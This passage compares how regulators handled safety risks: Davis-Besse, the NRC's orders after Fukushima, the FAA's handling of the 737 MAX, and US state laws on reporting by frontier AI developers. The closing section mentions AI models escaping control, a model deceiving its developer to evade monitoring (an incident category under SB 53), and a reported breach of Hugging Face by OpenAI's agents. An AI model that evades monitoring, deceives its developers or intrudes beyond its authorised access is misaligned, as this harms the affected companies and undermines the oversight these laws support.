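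In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million for violations that included inaccurate statements. In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past the end of 2001. That month the NRC also barred a former engineering manager from the industry for at least five years. A jury later convicted him, but an NRC licensing board set aside the ban because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false.

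FirstEnergy spent about $23 million on replacement electricity during a 42-day refuelling shutdown in 2000. At that rate, the $28 million penalty would have covered roughly seven weeks, about the length of the delay. A penalty of that size may cancel the gain from misleading a regulator, but it only weakly deters a company that thinks it will probably not be caught. The prosecution also came four years after the decision, too late to protect anyone living near the plant.

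### Whether a shorter window would have helped

One explanation of the failure is that the NRC gave FirstEnergy too long. Davis-Besse ran for 197 days after the bulletin with a hole growing in its vessel head. Under FirstEnergy's original plan, the reactor would have run until the end of March, only about two weeks before the earliest date the NRC later thought the head might have failed. An earlier inspection would have reduced that danger.

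But the response window was only 30 days, and FirstEnergy answered at about the time it closed. FirstEnergy and the NRC spent most of the 197 days arguing about the answer and waiting for the agreed shutdown. If the NRC had allowed ten days, it would probably have received the same misleading account of past inspections three weeks earlier. The corrosion was already years old, so no response window in 2001 could have prevented it. An earlier inspection deadline, backed by an order, would have made a difference.

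The evidence better fits the other explanation, that nobody could check FirstEnergy's answers without stopping the reactor to look. NRC staff correctly inferred from other plants that the nozzles were probably cracked, but they could not infer from this what the acid had done to the reactor head. FirstEnergy could describe past inspections, but its account was unreliable. The bulletin let an owner postpone a new inspection by submitting more answers that only an inspection could check.

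Still, the NRC could have tested FirstEnergy's account without closing the plant, because its inspectors on site had seen signs of trouble. GAO lists several:

- Workers cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Before 1998 the coolers had seldom needed it.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. Between 1998 and 2002, boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust particles.
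- After repairs in 1999, unexplained leakage of coolant stayed at more than twice its earlier level, though well below the NRC's limit.
- A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, and said he would not have thought them important at the time.

Together these signs were good reason to doubt FirstEnergy's account and insist on an inspection, though none of them proved that there was a cavity. But resident inspectors did not know what the signs might mean, and the specialists who might have known did not hear about them. More time would not have helped the regulator solve that problem unless somebody had brought the two groups together.

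After the discovery, the NRC issued Bulletin 2002-01 on 18 March 2002, asking owners of pressurised water reactors what they had done to meet the safety rules and why they believed their plants complied. Owners had 15 days to answer about the vessel head and 60 days to answer about the rest of the system that contains the reactor's coolant. The first bulletin had allowed 30 days, so the NRC halved the time for the most urgent subject and doubled it for the wider review. This staged disclosure suited the problem because an owner could report the state of one component long before it could review every pipe and valve.

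The 15-day answers were still the owners' own accounts of their plants. An owner that had never cleaned its vessel head could report this quickly, but it could not describe the condition of the metal under the deposits. The NRC therefore required more extensive examinations of vessel heads and trained its inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid.

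## Reactor safety reviews after Fukushima

With Davis-Besse, the NRC asked questions first and never issued its order. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, it did both on the same day, 12 March 2012. It ordered the owners of American reactors to add emergency equipment and sent them letters demanding new analyses of the earthquakes and floods their plants might face. Owners had to install most of the equipment by the end of 2016 at the latest and had up to about seven years to finish the analyses. Their reactors could keep running throughout. In 2019 the NRC's five commissioners split over whether owners had to protect the new equipment against the hazards the analyses had found.

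### The accident and the first review

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant. The three running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami more than 14 metres high flooded the site, and five of the six units lost all alternating current. According to the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), operators lost the ability to cool the fuel in Unit 1 after several hours, in Unit 3 after about 36 hours, and in Unit 2 after about 70 hours.

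NRC inspectors checked American plants within weeks. They found no single problem that posed a significant safety issue, but some pumps failed when tested, and owners had stored some emergency equipment where a flood or earthquake could disable it. An NRC task force made its recommendations in July 2011, and the agency's staff then ranked them. The staff saw no imminent threat that required immediate action, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and gave priority to measures that the agency had the resources to start without delay. In December Congress told the NRC to make owners re-evaluate earthquakes, floods and other external hazards "as expeditiously as possible", but set no date.

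### The power to demand sworn answers

The NRC sent the letters under section 50.54(f) of its regulations, which it had also used for the Davis-Besse bulletin. The section lets the NRC demand sworn answers at any time before a reactor's licence expires, to help it decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke that licence.

The section also requires the NRC to set out its reasons before it sends a request, to ensure that the possible safety significance of the issue justifies the burden on the owner, unless it is only checking that a plant complies with its existing licence. The NRC could therefore ask whether a flood wall is as high as the licence requires without giving reasons, but it would need to give reasons for asking whether that height is still enough.

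In its 2012 letters, NRC mainly asked the harder kind of question. NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to Title 10* (2012) put the average burden at 13,300 hours per plant, compared with 140 hours for the bulletin that Davis-Besse's owner answered in 2001. Detailed risk assessments accounted for 6,200 of the 13,300 hours, inspections for 4,000, hazard analyses for 3,000 and emergency planning for 100.

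The NRC justified this by explaining that engineers had designed each plant for the worst natural events they thought plausible at the time, and that the agency had never systematically updated those assumptions. Two reactors on one site could even be designed for different floods because the NRC had licensed them in different years. The staff also worried about a "cliff-edge" effect, in which a slightly higher flood disables many more safety systems, so that underestimating the worst flood by a small amount might lead to a much worse accident.

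### The equipment orders

The NRC issued three orders, none of which depended on the results of the new analyses:

- **Emergency cooling.** Every plant had to be able to keep its reactors and used fuel cool, and its containment buildings intact, if all its reactors lost power and their normal access to cooling water at once. Operators would start with installed equipment, then use portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally bring in supplies from elsewhere.
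- **Vents.** NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012) applied to boiling-water reactors with two types of containment, known as Mark I and Mark II. Owners of the Mark I type had to improve their existing vents and owners of the Mark II type had to install them, the trade publication Power Magazine explained.
- **Pool gauges.** NRC's *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012) required every plant to have reliable instruments for the pools that hold used fuel, so that operators could tell how much water was left.

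The NRC had required emergency cooling plans once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but those plans were designed for damage to part of a single reactor. Fukushima showed that one event could disable several reactors at once. It also showed what could happen when vents were unreliable and the limits on using them were too strict, as one NRC commissioner wrote in 2012.

All three orders took effect immediately, but owners had time to comply. Under the cooling order, an owner had 20 days to object or ask for a hearing. The owner had to submit a full plan by 28 February 2013 and report progress every six months. The owner then had two refuelling cycles to finish the work, and had to finish by 31 December 2016 at the latest. Senior NRC officials could relax these conditions if an owner showed good cause.

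The NRC's backfit rule normally requires it to show that a new demand on an existing plant will bring a substantial safety gain worth the cost. The NRC can skip this test for measures it considers necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, as it did for the cooling and vent orders. The commissioners described the pool gauges as "enhanced protection" instead, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders*.

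The NRC reasoned that compliance normally shows that a plant is safe enough, but that new information can show the requirements themselves are too weak. It did not accuse any plant of breaking its licence. This avoided the problem in the Davis-Besse case, where managers wanted proof of a violation that only a shutdown could provide.

### The schedule for the analyses

In the letters, the NRC called for staged disclosure, starting with the quickest checks. NRC staff also ranked the plants so that those with the most worrying hazards would finish their detailed assessments sooner. The dates in brackets are calculated from the intervals the NRC set.

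| What the owner had to send | Which plants | When it was due |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of emergency communications | All | Within 90 days (June 2012) |
| Report on inspections of existing earthquake and flood defences | All | Within 180 days of the NRC's approval of an inspection method (about November 2012, if approval came in May as expected) |
| New flood analysis | All, in priority order | Within one to three years (March 2013 to March 2015) |
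| New earthquake analysis | Central and eastern states | Within 18 months (September 2013) |
| New earthquake analysis | Western states | Within three years (March 2015) |
| Full assessment of flood protection | Plants where the new flood exceeded the design | Within two years of the flood analysis |
| Earthquake risk assessment | Higher-priority plants that needed one | Within three years of the NRC's ranking |
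| Earthquake risk assessment | Lower-priority plants that needed one | Within four years of the NRC's ranking |

Owners of western reactors had longer for the earthquake analysis because they had to build regional models of faults and ground motion, while experts had just completed a shared model for the rest of the country. An owner that could not meet a date for the hazard analyses or inspections had to say so within 90 days of the letter, propose another date and explain why its alternative was acceptable.

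The inspections were called walkdowns because teams walked through the plant checking equipment against the licence. The teams had to confirm, for example, that water could not enter through cable trenches and that staff could put up temporary barriers in a storm. The walkdowns needed no new theory of earthquakes or floods, and an owner could start repairing a leaking seal as soon as it found one.

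For the flood analysis, engineers could start with simple, pessimistic assumptions. If the resulting flood was still below the plant's design level, they could stop. If not, they could refine the calculation with better data about the site. This concentrated the effort on plants where the answer was in doubt.

The earthquake analysis compared newly estimated ground motion with the shaking the plant could withstand and still shut down safely. If the design covered the new estimate, the owner needed no further risk assessment, though it might have to check equipment sensitive to rapid vibration. Otherwise the owner had to examine how much shaking beyond the design its equipment could survive, or estimate the probability that an earthquake would damage the core. The NRC would rank the plants that needed this further assessment by how far the new estimate exceeded the design, how severe the hazard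 was and what earlier studies had found about the plant's strength.

Under this schedule, the staff planned to rank the plants in each region about 30 days after the last owner replied, so one late reply could delay the ranking of more dangerous plants.

The NRC had also learned from a similar exercise in 1991, when it asked owners to find their plants' "vulnerabilities" to external events but did not define the word. Almost all owners reported no vulnerabilities to earthquakes, yet 70% of plants proposed improvements. In most cases the owners never told the NRC that they had completed the work. In 2012 the NRC defined a vulnerability as an important safety feature that nobody had shown would work under the newly calculated hazard, so an owner could no longer dismiss a weakness just because nobody had proved that the equipment would fail.

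### When the new hazard exceeded the design

If the hazard analysis showed an earthquake or flood worse than the plant was designed for, the owner had to send an interim evaluation with the analysis, before completing the full assessment. The evaluation listed what the owner had done or planned to do about the difference. For example, if a plant designed for a five-metre flood now faced a six-metre one, its owner would have to explain how it was dealing with the extra metre.

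But the NRC did not say what that answer had to be, or how large a difference would require a shutdown. The letters also did not change any plant's design basis (the events that its licence requires it to withstand), so a plant that could not withstand the new flood might still comply with its licence. The NRC would decide in a later phase whether to require permanent changes. Owners did have to put equipment into their repair programmes straight away if the walkdowns found that it fell short of the existing licence.

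Interim flood measures also needed close checking. The task force thought some plants relied too much on sandbags, temporary walls and quick action by staff. In the 1990s one owner had assumed its staff could stack sandbags nine feet (2.7 metres) high, and several had counted on improvised barriers without showing that they had tested them. Such an interim plan could formally satisfy the request but leave the plant almost as exposed to flooding as before.

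### Why the reactors kept running

The NRC concluded that existing rules and equipment made an accident like Fukushima unlikely in the United States, so continued operation posed no imminent risk. But it also called the new cooling equipment necessary for adequate protection. Both can be true if a weakness is tolerable for a few years but not for the decades a reactor may run. The length of the delay therefore matters, and the NRC did not calculate how much risk the schedule would add.

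The regulator had some evidence about earthquakes. Its staff had known since 2005 that the hazard at some central and eastern plants was higher than their designers had thought. A study they finished in 2010 found no immediate safety concern, although the estimated yearly risk of core damage from earthquakes had changed by between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at some plants. If those changes are read as increases that lasted seven years, the added risk at such a plant would be between about 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 1,400. The higher risk is hard to call negligible, especially with several plants affected, though core damage does not always release much radioactivity.

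The case for waiting was weaker for floods. The letters contained no comparable risk estimate, and most owners had used qualitative screening to judge their flood risk in the 1990s. The NRC was relying partly on plant designs whose flood assumptions it had just questioned. The portable equipment partly made up for this, since a spare pump can cool a reactor whatever caused the loss of power. But the pump helps only if the flood has not already reached it, and this became the central issue in the 2019 vote.

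### What happened to the deadlines

Most of the safety improvements were in place by the end of 2016. According to the NRC, every operating reactor had met the order on pool gauges by 30 June 2017 and the order on emergency cooling by 18 June 2018. The last plants met the cooling order about 18 months after its original final deadline, and the NRC finished inspecting the cooling equipment in June 2019. According to an interview in Nuclear Plant Journal, the NRC also replaced the vent order with a stricter one because it decided that the vents should work even after severe damage to the core. Owners who had begun planning under the first order then had to meet additional requirements.

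The analyses took longer. The NRC had aimed to collect enough information to decide on most plants within five years and expected to have it for all of them within seven, by March 2019. In January 2019 the commissioners acknowledged that much of the work was complete but some letters were still open. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019) records their instruction to close the rest quickly, on a timescale that matched each item's safety significance, but they set no new final date.

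Under the original timetable, the flood assessments should have ended by about March 2017 and the earthquake assessments for central and eastern plants by late that year. Only lower-priority western plants could still have been on that timetable in 2019. A plant whose letter was still open had not necessarily answered late, because the NRC also had to review the answer and decide whether to act.

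### The vote on the new hazards

The orders bound existing licence holders, and the NRC wanted a permanent regulation that would also cover future ones. In December 2016 its staff sent the commissioners a draft that went further than the orders, requiring owners to give the emergency equipment reasonable protection against the newly calculated floods and earthquakes and to hold drills in using it. The staff had reason to expect support, since the commissioners had decided in March 2015 that owners should account for the new flood hazards in their emergency cooling plans.

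On 24 January 2019 the commissioners approved the regulation by three votes to two but removed those requirements. *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the majority rejected large parts of the staff's text. NRC's *SRM-M190124A* (2019), the index to the decision, lists joint views from Chairman Kristine Svinicki and commissioners Annie Caputo and David Wright, and separate views from Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns.

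The majority argued that the orders already provided adequate protection. It therefore applied the cost test to the drills and some other additions, and found no basis for concluding that they would make plants substantially safer. NRC guidance would still recommend drills. The majority left the new hazards to the existing reviews under section 50.54(f), in which staff decide plant by plant whether to change a licence. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the majority also held that the NRC should not create binding requirements through internal staff instructions, like the one from 2015. Burns replied that the majority had effectively dismissed the 2015 decision and would "significantly weaken" the agency's most lasting response to Fukushima.

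In an NRC letter of May 2019, Baran called the vote a "complete U-turn". He wrote that the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found that the new hazards had to be addressed to protect the public adequately. No public comment on the proposed regulation, he added, had questioned the need to protect the equipment. He said changes at individual plants were never meant to replace the general requirement. He also objected that owners could rely on flood estimates that were mostly decades old, even though climate change was altering the hazard.

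The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) claimed that the decision would leave plants "dangerously vulnerable" to major floods and earthquakes. Senators Tom Carper and Sheldon Whitehouse, both Democrats on the Committee on Environment and Public Works, wrote to Svinicki that the NRC had backtracked unnecessarily. According to RadWaste Monitor, she replied in May that the reviews of every site "sufficiently addressed this issue" because the NRC would act at individual plants where the results warranted it.

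Svinicki was right that the NRC kept the power to act. The vote alone also does not show how vulnerable any plant was to flooding, because an owner could protect its equipment without a rule. But the staff's draft would have required an owner that found a bigger flood was possible to protect its pumps and generators against it. The majority's final version let the owner keep planning for the smaller flood it had previously assumed, unless the NRC made a separate decision about that plant. Baran's criticism is strongest here, because emergency equipment is of little use if the flood that disables the plant also disables the equipment.

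The order of the deadlines contributed to the problem. Owners had to submit their equipment plans in February 2013, before any of the new flood analyses were due, and some were not due until 2015. The NRC had good reason to order the equipment first, because waiting for the analyses would have left the plants without the extra pumps for longer. But it could have told owners in 2012 that they would later have to protect the equipment against whatever flood they found. Owners could then have chosen storage sites with room for error, which would probably have cost less than moving or strengthening the storage later. The regulation that the NRC published on 9 August 2019, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), did not include this requirement.

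## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted much faster than the NRC had at Davis-Besse. Within nine days it ordered airlines to add emergency instructions to the aircraft's flight manual, but it set no deadline for fixing the software that created the danger. In December its staff estimated that the software, if left unchanged, would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

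### What the software did

The MAX was a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch from the previous model without simulator training, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the two models feel alike. When MCAS detected a high angle of attack, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

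MCAS relied on a single sensor. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* quotes the Department of Transportation's Inspector General as saying that Boeing had not rated the risks as catastrophic and so had not added a backup. A faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight, then do it again after the pilots had corrected it. On Lion Air flight 610 this happened more than 20 times. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

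Few people outside Boeing understood MCAS before the Lion Air crash. In 2016, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but later delegated the final approval to Boeing. When Boeing changed the system, the FAA's flight-test staff heard about it but its certification engineers did not, according to Courthouse News. Those engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the crash.

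### The emergency directive

On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty sensor readings. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) made similar instructions compulsory the next day. Airlines had three days to add them to the flight manual.

Pilots had to watch for the stabiliser moving without a command, together with any of nine other signs. These included disagreement between instruments and a stall warning that shook the control column on one side only. The pilots then had to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser:

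1. Disconnect the autopilot and control the nose with the column and the electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser.
2. If the stabiliser moves when the pilot relaxes the column, switch off the electric trim and leave it off for the rest of the flight.
3. If the stabiliser still moves, hold its wheel still and adjust it by hand.

The FAA called the directive "interim action". It changed what pilots did but left the software and the single sensor as they were. Stephen Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, told the House committee that the agency had already decided on a design change as the permanent solution. In the directive, however, the FAA said only that it "might consider further rulemaking" if it later identified a final action.

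The directive did not mention MCAS either, because the FAA had removed the name from the draft. Dickson explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser, not diagnose MCAS. That is a good reason to keep an emergency checklist short, but it doesn't explain why pilots could not read about the system beforehand. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the list of signs was too vague to identify an MCAS failure, which looked different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser. She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training.

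Boeing's bulletin had warned that the stabiliser could start moving again five seconds after pilots released the trim switches. The FAA's text for the manual left out this warning. One of the nine signs, an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, worked on fewer than 20% of the aircraft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines by name on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

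### The December risk analysis

On 3 December FAA staff estimated the danger of continued flight, using the agency's standard method for aircraft already in service. According to the House Transportation Committee, they assumed that:

- the fleet would eventually number 4,800 aircraft, with a life of 30 years
- one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake
- a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft

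Even with its directive in force, the FAA projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of the MAX fleet, which Gizmodo, relaying the Wall Street Journal, gives as 30 to 45 years. The projection assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would react successfully to an MCAS malfunction within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

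A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depended on the pilots. The expected number of crashes is

*A* × *f* × *q*

where *A* is the number of years flown by all the aircraft together, *f* the number of false activations per aircraft per year and *q* the share of crews who fail to cope. If 4,800 aircraft fly for 30 years, *A* is 144,000. For 15 crashes with *q* at 1 in 100, *f* must be about 0.0104, or one false activation for every 96 years of flying by one aircraft.

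The FAA expected Boeing to have a software correction by July 2019, so the case for letting the aircraft fly depended on the risk over the next seven months rather than 30 years. With an average of about 400 aircraft in service, the same formula gives 0.024 expected crashes in that time, or about a 1 in 41 chance of another crash. If the fleet's life is 45 years instead of 30, the chance falls to about 1 in 60. The table shows the effect of changing only the assumption about pilots.

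| Share of crews who fail | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 20 | 75 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.2 |

The choice depended on how much risk the interim measure removed, as in the expected-loss calculation for the imaginary plant. If half the crews failed, the FAA should have expected another crash before the correction was ready. Even a risk of 1 in 41 was substantial for an accident that would kill about 190 people. A review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the analysis on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying.

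The FAA had little evidence that 99 crews in 100 would cope. In a notice issued after the second crash, the agency said it had run simulator sessions to verify the procedure (FAA, 2019). But the Inspector General found in 2023 that the FAA lacked measured data on how pilots react to abnormal situations (Sawt Beirut, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). FAA guidance assumed that a pilot would recognise a runaway stabiliser and react in four seconds.

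In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing told the House committee that it could find no record of giving the FAA this result. The result was a good reason to test more crews before relying on them to respond quickly, though one slow response doesn't establish a failure rate.

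Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the number at risk to 387. Pausing deliveries would have limited the risk without grounding aircraft already in service, though it would have cost Boeing money.

### What the FAA learned while it waited

On 27 November a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the software changes might take "six weeks-ish". By the time of the second crash, Boeing was aiming for 12 April. The FAA's July date was later than both but still far too early. The aircraft returned to service only after being grounded for nearly two years, according to the television station KTVZ. A risk estimate that covers seven months cannot justify flying for longer, so the FAA would have needed a new one each time the date slipped.

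The FAA also learned that Boeing's original safety analysis had gaps. In a presentation on 17 December, Boeing acknowledged that it had completed its analysis of failures before redesigning MCAS and had not repeated the analysis afterwards. It had also judged repeated false activations to be no worse than a single one. Boeing maintained that none of this broke FAA rules.

In January 2019 the FAA began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS. FAA staff then concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer of Boeing's safety assessment could not have fully understood how the system worked, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. They nevertheless found that Boeing had complied with the rules. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

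Boeing wrote to the FAA on 30 January that the differences MCAS made did not affect pilots' skills or flight safety, and proposed that pilots' training on it consist only of reading. On 14 February FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two leading members of the House committee as a "one-off".

The discoveries about Boeing's analysis gave the FAA good reason to reconsider the directive. Without a proper study of repeated activations, nobody could be confident that 99% of crews would survive them. But the FAA treated the review of MCAS as a check on whether Boeing had followed the certification rules. Even a thorough check of that kind would not have shown whether the aircraft was safe to fly that month.

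### The second crash and the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators later reported that the pilots had switched off the electric trim, as the directive instructed, but could not move the stabiliser by hand. They then appear to have switched the trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The interim measure failed even though this crew had recognised the problem and begun the right procedure.

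China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and Canada on 13 March. The United States grounded it later that day, after every other country had done so, according to KTVZ.

The FAA had said in its notice that it did not yet have data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions". Airlinerwatch (2023) reports that the agency received preliminary flight data on 11 March, but that the data was not detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air flight. Officials also had information about the aircraft's configuration that suggested MCAS might not be responsible. When the FAA grounded the MAX, it cited new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking that showed similarities between the two flights.

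Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the aircraft sooner, but senior officials overruled them, according to AP's *Report FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023). One engineer's unfinished analysis put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. The Inspector General also found that FAA officials were frustrated that foreign regulators had acted before having data linking the crashes.

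The FAA already had an estimate that it could check against events. If its assumption about pilots was right, the chance of a second MCAS crash between the directive and 10 March was only about 1 in 90. If most crews could not cope with a false activation, such a crash was likely, because the simplified calculation above predicts about one false activation in those four months. The second crash was therefore strong evidence against the assumption, unless it had nothing to do with MCAS. It was reasonable to distrust raw flight data, but the FAA could have grounded the aircraft while it found out whether MCAS was involved, as other regulators did.

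The earlier decision exposed passengers to far more risk than the three-day delay, which attracted much of the criticism. On the same figures, we would expect about one false activation across the whole fleet in the four months after the directive, compared with about 0.03 in three days.

### The findings and the replies

Peter DeFazio, the House committee's Democratic chairman, accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with public safety, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). His staff concluded that Boeing and the FAA had been too quick to blame the Lion Air pilots and too slow to recognise the design's faults. They also argued that the rules must be flawed if an aircraft model could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

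Dickson replied that the agency had believed its directive was sufficient, Aerospace America reports. He also told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it did the risk analysis. But he later said in written answers that the agency knew after that crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The FAA did not need the results of the full investigation, which took another year, because it had already declared on 7 November that the aircraft had an unsafe condition.

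Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, defended the decision to let the aircraft fly until the software was ready. He told committee staff that pilots are "part of the system" and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. Boeing had given the American Airlines pilots the same explanation in November. Bahrami said he did not know the details of the December analysis, and the committee never established which senior FAA leaders had seen it.

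The committee's leading Republicans interpreted the evidence differently. They argued in *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020) that the FAA had followed its certification process but relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* supports part of each view. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations and promised to complete them by 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2021). Boeing said it had cooperated with the review and had already made several of the recommended changes.

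A 2023 Inspector General report examined how the FAA had assessed the risk after each crash. The agency's steps were consistent with its own process, HSToday reports, but it had not updated its guidance for that process in more than a decade, and its engineers did not all receive the same training. The FAA accepted all seven recommendations in this report too.

Congress also ordered an independent review of the risk method. The National Academy of Sciences made 13 recommendations, to be completed within six to 18 months, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. But its reviewers could not assess the December 2018 analysis because FAA managers refused to discuss it with them, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

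## US state laws on frontier AI reporting

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish safety documents, send the state summaries of some risk assessments and submit brief reports of serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the duties in the other two states start in 2027 and 2028. None of the three laws lets officials stop a model because they think it is dangerous. The states' powers are much weaker than those of the FAA, which could ground an aircraft, and the NRC, which could close a reactor, even if both hesitated to do so.

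### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier models, and convened a working group to propose an alternative. The group published its final report, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, in June 2025. SB 53 was an attempt to put its recommendations into law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called an earlier text of the bill "very light-touch" because it relied on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cal OES (2025), the state's Office of Emergency Services.

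California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

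The developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, but it must comply with the framework it publishes and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could weaken a commitment without the public knowing for a month.

**The transparency report is due no later than the model's release.** It contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The system card that a company publishes with a new model can serve as the report. SB 53 has no waiting period, so officials may first read the summary on the day customers start using the model. The operator of a new British chemical plant, by contrast, must wait for the regulator's conclusions before starting up.

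This report is required only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, and giving them access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. For internal deployment, a large developer must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable" schedule. A developer that finishes a worrying assessment just after sending a summary could keep using the model for nearly three months before reporting the assessment.

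Incidents have a shorter deadline. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
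- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception category clearly covers near misses. Stolen weights do not count under the first category until somebody is hurt, and the thief might not misuse them until months after the theft. The definition may also exclude a serious intrusion that injures nobody, such as the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. British chemical operators, by comparison, must consider near misses when deciding whether to revise their safety reports.

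### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The first version prohibited developers from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm, according to *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

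The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with one modelled closely on SB 53. From 1 January 2027, New York will use the same size thresholds and require the same framework, release report and internal-use summaries. The summaries and incident reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will have to send summaries every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule.

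Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 27 May 2026. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) expected it to take effect on 1 January 2027, with most operational requirements following by 2028. The law also copies much of SB 53 and adopts the 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's earlier drafts did require one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

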